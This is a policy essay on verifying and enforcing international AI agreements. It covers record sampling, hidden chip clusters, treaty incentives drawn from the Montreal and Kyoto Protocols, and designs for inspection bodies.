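Inspectors can't repeat everything a data centre does, because they would need another data centre of about the same size. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed checking training runs through records of the work. Scher and Thiergart draw on his proposal and suggest rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. A record might contain a saved copy of a half-trained model, the data and code for the next stretch of training, and the saved copy that followed. If rerunning that stretch doesn't turn the first copy into the second, something is wrong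 with the record.

How many records do inspectors need to check? Suppose that 1 per cent of them would reveal a breach to anyone who examined them. A randomly chosen record then has a 99 per cent chance of revealing nothing, and the chance that at least one of *n* records reveals the breach is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 230 records, this is 90 per cent.

| Share of records that would reveal the breach | Samples for a 90% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
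|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 | about 4,600 |

The number of samples inspectors need hardly depends on the total number of records in a large collection. They need about 230 whether the data centre holds 100,000 records or 100 million, so they can check a very large site with modest effort.

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose records at random, and only after the operator has committed to the records' contents, for instance by handing over their hashes. Otherwise the operator could alter the records it expected inspectors to read. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad record they examine. If they recognise only half, they need 460 samples instead of 230.

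Honest records must also pass, even though AI chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation, for example because they add numbers in a different order and round them differently. If one honest record in a thousand failed to match for such reasons, a sample of 230 would have a 21 per cent chance of including at least one false mismatch. Inspectors should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to look again, not as proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control these differences.

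Repeated checks are more likely to catch a long-running breach than a brief one. In a simulation in *Fides*, a device runs a hidden piece of training within otherwise permitted work. The chance of catching it is about 46 per cent if the breach lasts for one round of sampling, and more than 99.7 per cent if it lasts for ten.

If a breach takes place on undeclared chips, no record from the declared chips would reveal it. The 0.99 in the formula then becomes 1, and the chance of discovery is zero however many records the inspectors read. Privacy-preserving proofs also fail when chips are undeclared.

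A country that cheats would also choose the method less likely to be discovered. Suppose sampling catches 90 per cent of breaches on declared chips, and searches catch 20 per cent of breaches on hidden ones. A country that cares only about avoiding discovery will use hidden chips and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Raising the detection rate for declared chips to 99 per cent would not change that chance.

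### Finding chips that nobody declared

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a nuclear inspection system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors of an AI agreement would have the same difficulty with hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for these chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the compute needed for a breach falls.

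Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The public record is incomplete, so this doesn't mean anyone is hiding a million chips. A million is an upper limit on what somebody could hide, but a very loose one compared with the 29,000 chips that are enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations.

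Inspectors may know who owns a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres gave locations for only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it was limited to the biggest and most visible sites.

How easily inspectors can find a building depends heavily on its size. The next table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each site, along with the time the site would need for training runs of three sizes. The times assume 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, about what an Nvidia H100 can sustain.

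| Chips at the site | What is visible from outside | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A huge site that is difficult to conceal | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
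| 100 | Nothing distinctive | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if nobody tried to hide them. They rely on a single test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than a public experiment, but a site that a government disguised would be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

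Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. Smaller sites are also harder to pick out, because there are many more ordinary data centres of similar size. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of ordinary data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspectorate might be able to visit every suspicious site above 10 megawatts, but not every one above 0.1 megawatts.

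A country could also spread a training run over several small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* claims that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation stayed secret. In MIRI's proposed agreement, these methods include audits of chip suppliers, analysis of power use, inspections and protection for whistleblowers. This is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's caution about buildings, because a supplier or an unhappy engineer may still reveal a project that no satellite can find. MIRI's claim depends on the whole combination being in place and working.

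Members of an agreement would want a figure for the chance of detection. In the earlier example, a patient party complied if that chance was about 6 per cent a quarter, while a party that expected the race to end soon needed 50 per cent. The phrase "highly unlikely" can't be compared with either number. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate an overall probability, and they point out that little is publicly known about what intelligence agencies can find.

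The number of hidden chips may become less of a problem over time, because if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a country can hide only the chips it already had when the agreement began. The first inventory would therefore matter more than any later one, and countries would have a reason to stockpile chips during the talks.

### What computing power doesn't reveal

Inspectors could count a training run's operations perfectly and still learn little about the resulting model. Suppose two companies each train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, below a limit of 10²⁶. One model writes polite replies to customers, and the other is very good at breaking into computers. Both companies may have used the same chips and the same amount of electricity. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the work on network taps, argues that totals like these aren't enough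 to catch covert development or use of AI.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists other claims that states may want to check, such as whether a developer ran specified safety tests, what the results were and how people use the model. Secure hardware could confirm that a developer ran an agreed test on the model it declared but, like a compliance review, couldn't confirm that the test was good enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is at such an early stage that many important properties may remain impossible to verify, even if the hardware works.

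Compute monitoring also misses much of the work that needs little compute. A developer can adapt an existing large model, or run a few copies of it, with far fewer chips than it took to train. Researchers can look for better algorithms in experiments too small to stand out in power readings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods governments might use to check limits on research itself, by finding covert projects, watching high-risk organisations, checking how declared chips are used and preventing the wider spread of dangerous capabilities. Such checks could intrude on a lot of harmless work, and the paper weighs the loss of privacy against their likely effect.

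Any fixed limit also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations when the agreement begins would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ two years later. A developer could then build it in 100 days with about 7,200 chips instead of 29,000. The run would fall below the limit, and the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Even if inspectors detected every run above 10²⁶ operations, models as capable as those the agreement was written to cover would go undeclared.

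Governments could lower the limit each year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor more companies and search for smaller sites. Existing proposals disagree about what the initial limit should be. Of the four that Koopmanschap and Barten compare on this point, two have the highest limit, banning anything above 10²⁷ operations, and one has the lowest, 10²⁴, which is a thousand times less. That proposal would also monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, which no satellite could identify.

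Governments might slow the decline by limiting chip production or research into more efficient algorithms, though Baker and colleagues consider this costly. They doubt that any agreement could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. In their view, inspectors would concentrate on the most advanced models so that governments could learn about new dangers and prepare defences before many others could build equally capable models.

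## What makes it worthwhile to join an agreement and stay in it?

Monitoring deters a party only if it expects to suffer when inspectors find a breach. Governments could write heavy penalties into an AI agreement, but nobody can force a country to join, and the penalties may keep it out.

### Joining and complying

A forum post from 2026 models the two decisions separately. Its author has no formal training in game theory and chose the numbers for illustration, but the algebra is easy to check. Membership is worth *V* to a developer, staying out is worth 0, and following the rules costs *C*. A member that secretly cheats saves *C*, gains a further *G* and spends *H* on hiding the cheating. It then suffers a penalty *F* with probability *q*. A member that complies suffers the same penalty by mistake with probability *f*.

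A member does better to comply than to cheat when

(*q* − *f*)*F* > *G* + *C* − *H*,

and a developer that intends to comply gains by joining when

*V* − *C* − *fF* > 0.

The first condition sets a minimum penalty and the second a maximum. In the post, *V* grows with the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers. The post's starting values, multiplied by 100, are *V* = 48, *C* = 20, *G* = 35 and *H* = 10, with *q* at 50 per cent and *f* at 6 per cent.

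| | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty at which joining still pays |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values, with 60% of capacity covered | 102 | 467 |
| Half the chance of penalising a cheat | 237 | 467 |
| Twice the chance of penalising an honest member | 118 | 233 |
| Only 30% of capacity covered | 102 | 67 |

In the last row, no penalty works, because any penalty heavy enough to deter cheating also makes joining not worthwhile. The agreement has to become more valuable to its members or less burdensome to follow.

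In the model, staying out is worth zero, although outsiders also benefit if the members' restraint prevents a disaster. That shared safety therefore can't count towards *V*. Members have to get something that outsiders don't, or outsiders have to lose something by staying out.

### Four devices in two treaties

A treaty can be written to take effect only after enough important parties have joined, so that no party has to comply while most of its rivals remain free. It can also reserve some benefits for members, restrict trade with outsiders, and compensate parties that would otherwise lose by joining. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, used these measures very differently.

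| Device | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum participation | 11 ratifications, covering two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986 | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |
| Benefits for members | Trade in the chemicals with other members | Trade in emission permits and credits |
| Trade measures against outsiders | Bans on trade in the chemicals and some products containing them | None |
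| Payments | A fund for developing countries' agreed extra costs | Credits for projects in developing countries, but no compensation for industrialised countries with costly targets |

A minimum participation rule can require every party to join before a treaty takes effect, so that the treaty fails if any one of them stays out. But as in Barrett's example, the others may still gain by going ahead without that party, and a party that expects them to do so can refuse to join without fearing that cooperation will collapse.

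A high threshold also gives bargaining power to whoever is needed to reach it. The United States, with about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold, rejected the treaty in 2001. The remaining countries could not reach the required 55 per cent without Russia's 17 per cent. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

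*Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes trade restrictions on non-members as a common treaty provision, often with an exemption for those that meet the treaty's requirements. The OECD called the Montreal Protocol's use of these restrictions novel. As more countries joined the protocol, those outside it had fewer places to sell ozone-destroying chemicals and fewer suppliers to buy them from. The amended text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) also recognises that developing countries need extra money and access to alternative technologies.

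India shows how the trade restrictions and the payments worked together. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India at first resisted joining because it planned to make and use more CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals. It joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members had promised to help pay for the switch away from CFCs.

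Canada's departure from Kyoto shows what happens when a treaty penalises breaches but not exit. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) quotes the economist William Nordhaus as saying of Kyoto's members, "There were no penalties for dropping out." Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. Kyoto required a country that exceeded its limit to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. In December 2011 Canada's government announced that it would withdraw, and said that staying would have meant spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emission credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty.

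The two treaties also dealt with very different problems, since replacing a few chemicals is much easier than replacing coal and oil. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2011) argues that the United States accepted the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of their expected costs and benefits. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) gives more credit to the Montreal Protocol's credible sanctions and enforcement. These explanations can both be right. American self-interest may explain why the Montreal Protocol got started, and its trade measures and payments may explain why countries such as India followed.

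### A climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested whether tariffs could give countries an incentive to join a climate treaty, which the Kyoto Protocol lacked. In his model, the members of a "climate club" agree on a minimum price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and assumed that each does whatever is best for its own national income. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100, with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent.

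A 4 per cent tariff reverses the United States' decision on whether to join. The next table assumes that all other high-income countries have joined and that the carbon price is $25.

| Net benefit to the United States, per year | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 4% tariff | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion |

In Nordhaus's model, no region joins without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent is enough for nearly complete success. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent achieves over 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff doesn't bring in every region. When he started the model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, the coalition always collapsed.

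Such small tariffs suffice partly because they apply to all imports. A tariff only on the carbon in traded goods would hardly affect American coal-fired power stations, since the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. The tariffs also benefit the countries that impose them, because a large buyer can shift part of the cost to foreign sellers. In the American example, a member gains $36.7 billion a year from trade. Nordhaus also assumes that countries have changed trade law to stop outsiders from retaliating. If outsiders did impose their own tariffs, members would gain less and might stop enforcing the rule.

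The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. An AI agreement could run into the same problem. Access to a market might persuade a developer to run more safety tests, but the same reward might be far too small to make it give up a year's lead.

Nordhaus excluded payments between members because he expected them to cause endless bargaining. Suppose three countries gain 300 by cooperating and split it equally, but any two can outvote the third. Two of them can propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third, who can respond by offering one of them a better deal, and any division can be overturned in this way. The Montreal Protocol limited the problem by tying payments to the extra costs of compliance instead of dividing up all the gains from the treaty. An AI agreement could likewise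 pay for a country's inspections and secure hardware, which would be easier to agree on than compensation for a technological lead the country might have won.

Getting governments to adopt such rules may be the hardest part. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* concludes that governments are less likely to agree to enforce participation, although an agreement that enforced it might secure the cooperation of all the key emitters.

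### Do treaties need penalties?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that lawyers and political scientists pay too much attention to sanctions, and that governments usually intend to keep their treaties. Officials save time by following an existing rule instead of reconsidering it, the terms reflect interests the government defended in the negotiations, and most states accept that treaties bind them. They attribute many apparent breaches to unclear wording, governments that lack the means to comply, and the time new policies take to work. For such breaches, clearer rules and practical help do more good than punishment, which is costly, hard to organise and may fail.

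Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high, but argue that this is because governments tend to sign treaties that require little change. Compliance would then be high even if enforcement mattered a great deal for more demanding treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, which may have chosen easier music. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, which were so high that the whale population crashed.

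Downs and his co-authors call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries with high tariffs agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by suspending the deal. Threatening a two-period suspension is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the suspension has to last longer. Even the threat of a permanent suspension can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

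The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was exceptionally ambitious and had more compliance problems than any other arms treaty. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding effectively to some they knew about or suspected. Neither unclear wording nor a lack of resources explains all of these problems.

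Some evidence counts against their view. They concede that the later US–Soviet missile treaties made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, though the end of the Cold War makes it hard to know what each country would have done without them. They also describe the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified it. That may be true of the countries that acted first, but India was planning to expand. There is also evidence against the other side's explanations. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe had clear wording and gave its members enough time, and members with more political capacity did not comply better.

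Both accounts describe breaches that could happen in AI. The dispute over what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about unclear wording, and a small country might lack the staff to check its data centres. In such cases inspectors could first ask for an explanation and offer help. But the argument for penalties is much stronger for a very deep agreement, such as one that required a country to give up what it saw as a decisive lead. Waiting would also be riskier than it is with air pollution, because a country that had 100 days to explain an undeclared training run before anyone acted might finish the run in that time.

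### Who punishes the cheat?

Parties can free-ride on others' restraint, and they can also free-ride on others' efforts to punish violations, which is called the second-order free-rider problem. Suppose one country breaks an AI agreement and ten others could stop selling it chips. Each country that stops loses sales worth 3 but helps deter later breaches, which is worth 1 to each of the ten. If all ten stop, each gains 7 overall. But whatever the others do, each country is better off by 2 if it keeps selling, so all ten may condemn the breach and wait for someone else to impose the ban.

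Ending the whole agreement after any breach also hurts the members that complied. Nordhaus favors small tariffs because the countries that impose them profit. Most sanctions on AI would lack that advantage. A country that bans chip exports loses sales and tax revenue, while a seller elsewhere may gain the customer.

An agreement can make punishment harder to avoid by requiring members to impose it. Under the Montreal Protocol, a member that trades in the chemicals it controls with a non-member is itself in breach. An AI agreement could require members to stop supplying a country once an independent body finds that it has committed a serious breach. Members would still have to penalise any that kept supplying the country, but they would not have to decide from scratch whether to respond to the original breach.

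Trade law shows the value of automatic penalties, but also that they work only while members keep the institution running. Before 1995, a country that lost a dispute under world trade rules could veto the ruling, and Downs and colleagues report that members had authorised sanctions only once. The WTO then made rulings take effect unless every member rejected them. But the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which from December 2019 had too few judges to hear new cases, so a losing country could stall a ruling by appealing.

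### What could members of an AI agreement share?

Nordhaus argues that a successful club must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to its members. AI offers several benefits that members might be able to withhold from outsiders in this way.

| Benefit for members | Why it might attract them | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Few companies make the best ones | A country can stockpile or smuggle chips, or make its own |
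| Cloud services | A provider can cut off access as soon as inspectors find a breach | They matter less to a developer with its own data centres |
| Access to markets | A frontier model is expensive and needs many customers | A secret state project doesn't need customers |
| Security information | Early warnings let members repair software before criminals attack it | Criminals can use outsiders' unrepaired computers to attack members |

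Chips are probably the most valuable of these benefits, but they keep working for years, so members have much less reason to stay once they have received them. Renting out computing power preserves the incentive because access can be withdrawn, but a government that worries about losing access will want to own its chips. Members might compromise by selling chips in batches, with each delivery depending on a clean inspection.

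Withholding security information from outsiders is the least attractive threat. When outsiders learn of a flaw in widely used software and install the repair, they protect both themselves and the members who exchange data with them. An agreement could still give members earlier warnings or help with repairs, as long as outsiders eventually received enough information to protect themselves.

Some countries would also need a positive reason to join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offers its members cooperation on civilian nuclear power. An AI agreement might similarly offer countries without frontier developers computing power for medicine or education. But this would give them some of the equipment needed to break the agreement, so inspectors would have to track the hardware.

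Computing capacity is a better measure of minimum participation than the number of countries, since a hundred governments without large data centres could do little to slow a race. A treaty might take effect once it covered 90 per cent of the computing power suitable for frontier training. If the United States and China each had more than a tenth of that power, either could block the treaty by staying out. This would protect each from having to hold back without the other, but either could use its veto to demand better terms.

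Excluding a country encourages it to join only if joining would end the exclusion. The American controls on chip sales to China that began in October 2022 limited China's access whether or not it accepted any safety rules. Such controls may slow a rival down, but they don't reward it for agreeing to inspections. For chip access to work as a membership benefit, a country would have to receive it automatically once it met published conditions. Some American officials might object to that, because a compliant China would still be a military rival and would have better chips.

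### Rival supply chains and closed clubs

A country shut out of the best chips has a strong reason to make its own. Suppose exclusion costs it 10 a year, building a domestic industry takes five years and costs a further 20, and joining the agreement costs 6 a year. Staying out costs 70 over those five years, after which the country no longer depends on the members. Joining costs 60 over ten years but 90 over fifteen. Ignoring the usual discount for future costs, a country that plans ten years ahead is better off joining, while one that plans fifteen years ahead is better off building its own industry.

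A new supplier would weaken the agreement for everyone, since it could sell to other outsiders and its chips might be missing from the inspectors' inventory. It's hard to say how much excluding a country speeds up its own chipmaking, because China was trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips well before 2022. A country may also prepare for exclusion before anyone threatens to exclude it. An agreement might get the most from chip access by offering it early and reliably, while building a domestic industry is still slow and expensive.

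Members may instead want to keep outsiders out. In Nordhaus's American example, members make money from tariffs on non-members, which makes the penalty credible but also gives them a reason to delay new admissions. Leading AI developers would have a similar interest. If they helped write the conditions for buying chips or selling models, they could choose rules that they already met and smaller competitors couldn't afford. An inspection costing $5 million a year would take 0.25 per cent of a company's annual revenue if it earned $2 billion, but half if it earned $10 million.

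The agreement can't simply exempt small developers, because a company with little revenue may still build a dangerous model. It could instead base its duties on a developer's computing power and its models' abilities, and subsidise inspections for developers that can't afford them. It could also copy the exemption for outsiders that meet a treaty's requirements, by letting any developer buy chips if it accepts the same inspections as members. Incumbents then couldn't cite safety as a reason to keep such a developer out.

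## Which bodies would check developers, and who would check those bodies?

Tariffs, chip bans and the loss of membership benefits all depend on somebody deciding that a party has broken the agreement. An international agency could send its own inspectors to developers, or national regulators could inspect developers while an international body supervised the regulators. Alternatively, many bodies with overlapping powers could watch the developers and one another, with no body above them.

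A hypothetical case shows how these arrangements differ. An agreement requires developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer in Country A secretly starts a 100-day run of that size on 29,000 chips. On day 40 an engineer at the data centre reports it, leaving 60 days to stop the run. Country A's armed forces want the model, so its government would like the developer to finish.

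### An international agency with its own inspectors

If the agreement has an agency like the IAEA, the engineer writes to it directly. Its analysts compare the report with satellite images and their register of chips, and ask Country A to explain. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, inspectors go to the site to count chips and read logs. The agency's staff see the raw evidence, and a board of member states decides whether it amounts to a breach. MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, assigns this kind of monitoring to a technical body within a coalition led by the United States and China.

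Suppose Country A takes a week to reply and argues for another week about access, the inspectors spend a week on site, and the board meets a week later. The board then makes its finding on day 68, with 32 days to spare.

The penalty may take much longer. In Iran's case, more than four years passed between the exile group's disclosure and the UN Security Council's first sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can also veto sanctions, so an agency that relied on the Council would have no way to penalize the two countries that matter most.

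MIRI's draft avoids the veto by letting members act themselves. They could seize chips, hack a project to sabotage it or, in extreme cases, attack the hardware. That makes false alarms far more dangerous. In the earlier example with one cheat among twenty parties, an accused party was guilty slightly less than half the time, which is too uncertain to justify an attack. Threats against a country with nuclear weapons would also be hard to believe.

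Country A's best defence is to keep the inspectors out. Everyone can see a refusal, but it doesn't prove a breach, because a country may also refuse out of fear of spying, as Coe and Vaynman argued about Iraq. The agreement could make refusal itself a breach, so the board would not have to guess what was inside the building.

### National regulators with an international examiner

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check that each country's laws and regulator met a common standard. Members could ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling chips to those countries.

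Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a similar system, although he names his agency after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would monitor national regimes and later try out inspections of data centres. States without a certified regime could not import advanced chips, and within each country, companies that refused oversight could not acquire large numbers of them. He thinks chips suit this purpose better than nuclear goods do. Each type of sensitive equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. He acknowledges that the plan would become much less attractive if frontier training stopped needing so much computing power.

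Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited governments rather than airlines. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and following up on problems. They may visit an airline, mainly to see whether the regulator has been doing its job. If a country leaves a serious safety concern unresolved, ICAO publishes the concern.

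Other governments impose the penalty. ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found that the Thai regulator had not properly checked airlines before licensing them. It made this finding public in June. In December the United States, which runs its own assessments, barred Thai airlines from starting new American routes. Thailand then had to examine its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017.

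The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does much the same for laws against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Officials from other countries read a country's laws, visit for about two weeks, and grade both what the rules require and how well they work. The members then decide on the report by consensus. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they fix them. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks banks everywhere to take special precautions with them. An International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's foreign capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of national income on average.

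Pakistan's case resembles that of a government protecting its own developer. In February 2018, the United States wanted FATF to put Pakistan on its grey list for tolerating the financing of militant groups. China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey objected, but China and Saudi Arabia gave way, and Pakistan was listed that June. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a Pakistani court jailed Hafiz Saeed for financing terrorism. India and the United States had accused him for years of planning the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The timing suggests that the listing changed what Pakistan was willing to do, though it took almost two years.

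Powerful countries have less to fear from a poor FATF review. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for failing to find out who really owned American companies. The United States did well enough elsewhere to stay off the grey list, and Congress didn't pass a law on the subject until 2021. A country can also improve its laws without changing much in practice. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but that many still did poorly at enforcing them.

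In the invented case, certification would probably not stop the run. The international body has no right to enter the data centre, so it forwards the engineer's report, ideally with the name removed, to Country A's regulator. The regulator sees the evidence and decides what to do, and the government can tell it to do nothing. The developer finishes on day 100, while the next review may be years away. But the international body knows that it sent the report, so its reviewers can later ask for the regulator's file on it. If the file is empty, they have evidence against the regulator, even if they never learn what the chips were doing.

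### Overlapping bodies without a summit

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. She called a system "polycentric" if it has many decision-making centres that are formally independent but take each other into account. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes about a hundred fishers at Alanya in Turkey, who drew lots for fishing spots every September and then moved along one spot each day. Nobody had to pay for patrols. A fisher who took somebody else's good spot would meet its rightful user there that morning, and the others would back the rightful user because they wanted their own turns protected.

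AI developers can't see into each other's data centres in this way, and no daily rotation would bring a cheat face to face with the party it had cheated. An AI version would need outsiders who each see a different part of the evidence about the same activity and decide for themselves. In the invented case, the engineer might write to the European Commission, another country's AI institute and a journalist. The Commission could demand documents if the developer sold models in Europe. The chip maker could hold back its next delivery, and a cloud company could say whether the developer had rented extra capacity.

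In aviation, this kind of overlap has corrected a regulator that was too close to a company. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator, which had left much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees, at first said the model was safe to fly. China's regulator grounded it on 11 March and Europe's on 12 March, and the United States followed on 13 March. No international body had to vote, and the American government couldn't veto the other regulators' decisions.

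But these regulators could only ban the aircraft from their own skies, not stop Boeing from building it. Similarly, Country A's neighbours can't block a model that the developer uses only at home. They can impose trade penalties on the country, but each may wait for the others to act first. When Ostrom applied her ideas to climate change in 2009, she warned of free riding, inconsistent policies, unreliable certificates and polluting activity that moves elsewhere.

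### How much should one body control?

| | International agency | Certified national regulators | Overlapping bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the raw evidence | The agency's inspectors | Country A's regulator | Several bodies, each seeing a part |
| Who decides | A board of member states | The regulator judges the developer; the international body judges the country | Each body, within its own powers |
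| Who can block a finding | Enough board members to deny it a majority | Country A for its developer; Country A's allies, if the international body needs consensus | Each government can block only its own bodies |
| Who pays | Members, usually according to their wealth | Each country for its regulator; members for the reviews | Each body for its own work |
| What exposes a state that protects its developer | Its refusal to admit inspectors | A bad review, perhaps years later | Foreign bodies that reach a different conclusion |

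A single agency is best able to add up the parts of a training run split among several countries, because it would hold all the records. A single standard also stops developers from seeking out the most lenient inspector. A shared agency would need fewer specialists too. Suppose inspecting one country takes a team of ten specialists two months a year. Twenty countries with their own teams would need 200 specialists, most of them idle for ten months, while a shared agency could do the same work with 40.

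Those 40 people would also be a weak point. Most would come from the same few AI companies, and some would hope to return to them. They would hold a list of nearly every advanced chip in the world, along with secrets from every leading developer, which would make them targets for spies. A government that gained control of the agency could use it to hold back rivals' projects while overlooking its own.

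Having several bodies makes it harder to suppress a finding but makes a false accusation more likely. If Country A has a 50 per cent chance of blocking any one body, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of blocking all three bodies that decide independently. But if each body has a 5 per cent chance of accusing an innocent developer, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one of the three will.

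Different tasks can be done at different levels. In the 1970s Ostrom and her colleagues compared police forces in American cities. Small and medium-sized forces generally did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, while larger organisations did better at services such as crime laboratories. For AI, the chip register and the technical laboratories gain most from being shared. Sharing the decision to penalise a country helps less, because vetoes do the most damage there. An agency could send its inspectors' report to every member on the same day, before any vote, and leave each member to respond. Country A's friends could still protect it from a joint penalty, but they couldn't keep the facts from the other members.

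### Checking the inspectors

The United States and China have had a dispute of this kind in international sport. In early 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. China's national anti-doping agency concluded that a hotel kitchen had contaminated their food, and took no action against them. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees national agencies, decided not to appeal. Journalists first reported the case in 2024. An independent Swiss prosecutor appointed by WADA found its decision reasonable and saw no sign of favouritism. American officials were not satisfied, and the United States withheld its payment to WADA for that year.

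The swimmers may well have been innocent, but WADA couldn't convince its critics, partly because it had kept the case quiet for three years and then chosen its own reviewer. An AI inspectorate could expect the same suspicion whenever it cleared an American or Chinese developer. Requiring it to give all members its reasons for closing a case would help, as would having someone else choose the reviewer. As the withheld payment shows, a large contributor can also use its money to punish a finding it dislikes. Members could reduce that risk by paying several years in advance.

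WADA also tests its laboratories by sending them samples whose contents it knows, disguised as ordinary ones. A similar test for AI would need a cooperative data centre to hide some chips or run an undeclared job, with only a few people, all outside the inspectorate, aware of it. Members could learn a good deal from just five such tests, because an inspectorate that catches only half of all breaches would have a 3 per cent chance of finding all five.

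### What the United States and China have agreed

As of December 2026, no such body has authority over both American and Chinese developers. The two governments discussed an official AI dialogue in May but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. They formalised it in September as part of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, named Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the dialogue's leaders and said they had already held a first session.

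| What they announced | In what form | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments, September | What it should produce |
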